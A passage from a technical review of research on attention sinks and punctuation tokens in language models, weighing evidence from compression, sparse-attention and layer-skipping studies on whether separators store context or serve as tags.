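[SEP] attends only to itself here, as BERT's [SEP] mostly does, and it contains none of the text before it. But it isn't a no-op, because its value vector is long and the second layer depends on it. A separator attending to itself is therefore evidence against the idea that it stores context, but not against tagging.

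Zhang and colleagues prove that, with particular weights, this mechanism's answer approaches the correct average as the tag grows. This shows that the mechanism can solve the task, but it doesn't prove their claim that tasks like averaging require it.

#### Evidence from trained models

In Phi-3 Medium, one head in layer 3 had two sinks. Colouring the tokens by the main directions in which the head's outputs vary revealed groups that matched the sink each token attended to. A similar grouping appeared in layer 17.

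The groups in layer 3 follow almost automatically from the attention weights, since tokens that attend mainly to the same sink get similar outputs. Even a sink with a short value vector might produce visible groups, because the plots stretch the differences over the full colour range. The grouping in layer 17 is more informative, but only tokens after the second sink can attend to that sink, so the groups also separate earlier text from later text, which may differ for other reasons. To test whether later layers use the tag, one could subtract it from the tokens and see whether attention in those layers changes.

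Zhang and colleagues compared three methods of compressing Phi-3 Medium by 50%: OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT. OATS keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix (a part that acts in only a few directions), which the other two aren't designed to preserve. In one head in layer 36, OATS kept an attention sink that the other methods lost. The three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS model did better than the other two, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve.

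They argue that tags help the model keep the examples apart. This is plausible, but the compression methods change the whole model, which could harm its ability to learn from examples in many ways. They also removed the sinks from a single layer by setting its low-rank part to zero. Measuring accuracy with worked examples after that change would test their claim more directly.

Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, and the final version, *Attention Sinks*, makes a more careful theoretical claim. It presents a minimal problem that the mechanism can solve and shows that the mechanism emerges when a model is trained on it. It also reports that the tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. In that case the mechanism overlaps with storage, because if the tag comes from a full stop's value vector, the full stop must first have collected information about the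 statement.

### Models that rely on separators

*SepLLM* (2024), a design for long texts, uses punctuation deliberately. Each token can attend only to the first few tokens of the text, its recent neighbours and the separators in between. The idea is that each separator holds a compressed version of the segment before it. The paper tests this by hiding a fact, the "needle", in a long text and asking for it later. The model retrieved the needle in most cases. StreamingLLM, an earlier method by Xiao and colleagues, failed the same test. It keeps the first and recent tokens but not the separators.

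This comparison is good evidence that separators *can* carry information about distant text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models when the model was trained under the restriction. If separators are the only direct route to distant text, training will push information into them, and it might well do the same for every twentieth word if only those tokens stayed visible. An ordinary decoder can attend to the original words at any time, so it doesn't have to store information about them in separators.

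Results without extra training are therefore more relevant. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, include such a test. (They are not the Qiu and Wang of the gated-attention study.) Their method divides a text into blocks of 16 tokens and lets each query token attend only to the first block, its recent neighbours and the few other blocks that look most relevant. To judge a block's relevance, it compares the query with a representative key:

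$$M = \lambda M_0 + (1-\lambda) M_p$$

Here $M_0$ is the average key of all tokens in the block and $M_p$ is the average key of its punctuation marks. If a block contains a single comma and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the comma supplies 53% of the representative key instead of 6%.

The table gives Qwen3-0.6B's scores for finding a needle in texts of 4,000 tokens. InfLLM v2 is a similar method without the punctuation term. For the last two columns, the researchers first trained the model further with ordinary full attention.

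| Blocks selected | Base model: InfLLM v2 | Base model: with punctuation | Further trained: InfLLM v2 | Further trained: with punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| 4 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| 8 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 |

In the base model, punctuation keys help when the method can select only a few blocks. This suggests that a comma's key reflects the text around it. If every comma had the same key, the punctuation term would favour blocks with commas regardless of what they contained. But the advantage is small, and inconsistent in the model with further training. Giving extra weight to any single token might also help, because averaging 16 keys blurs them all. Using a random word's key in each block would test this.

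The method also uses punctuation only to choose blocks. The query token can then attend to all 16 tokens in a chosen block. The results therefore concern the keys of punctuation marks, not their value vectors, which would have to pass on any stored summary.

The skip gates in *What Layers When* provide evidence about how much context a punctuation mark takes in. Training penalises open gates, so a gate should stay open only where a layer's output is worth adding to the token's vector. According to the paper's summary, early layers use more computation on the start marker and punctuation, while deeper layers use more on content words. This would fit the idea that punctuation marks take in context in the early layers and that later layers only read it.

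The gates seem to pick out computation that matters. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 23.5% accuracy on two tests that require written-out reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 22.1% when it skipped 15% of its computation according to the gates, and to 1.7% with random skipping. But random skipping also affects the start marker, so the drop to 1.7% may have little to do with punctuation. Punctuation acting as a sink would also need some processing, since early layers have to give it the vector that attracts attention. Skipping only the attention step at punctuation marks could distinguish a sink from a store of context, because the remaining feed-forward step can't bring in context from other tokens.
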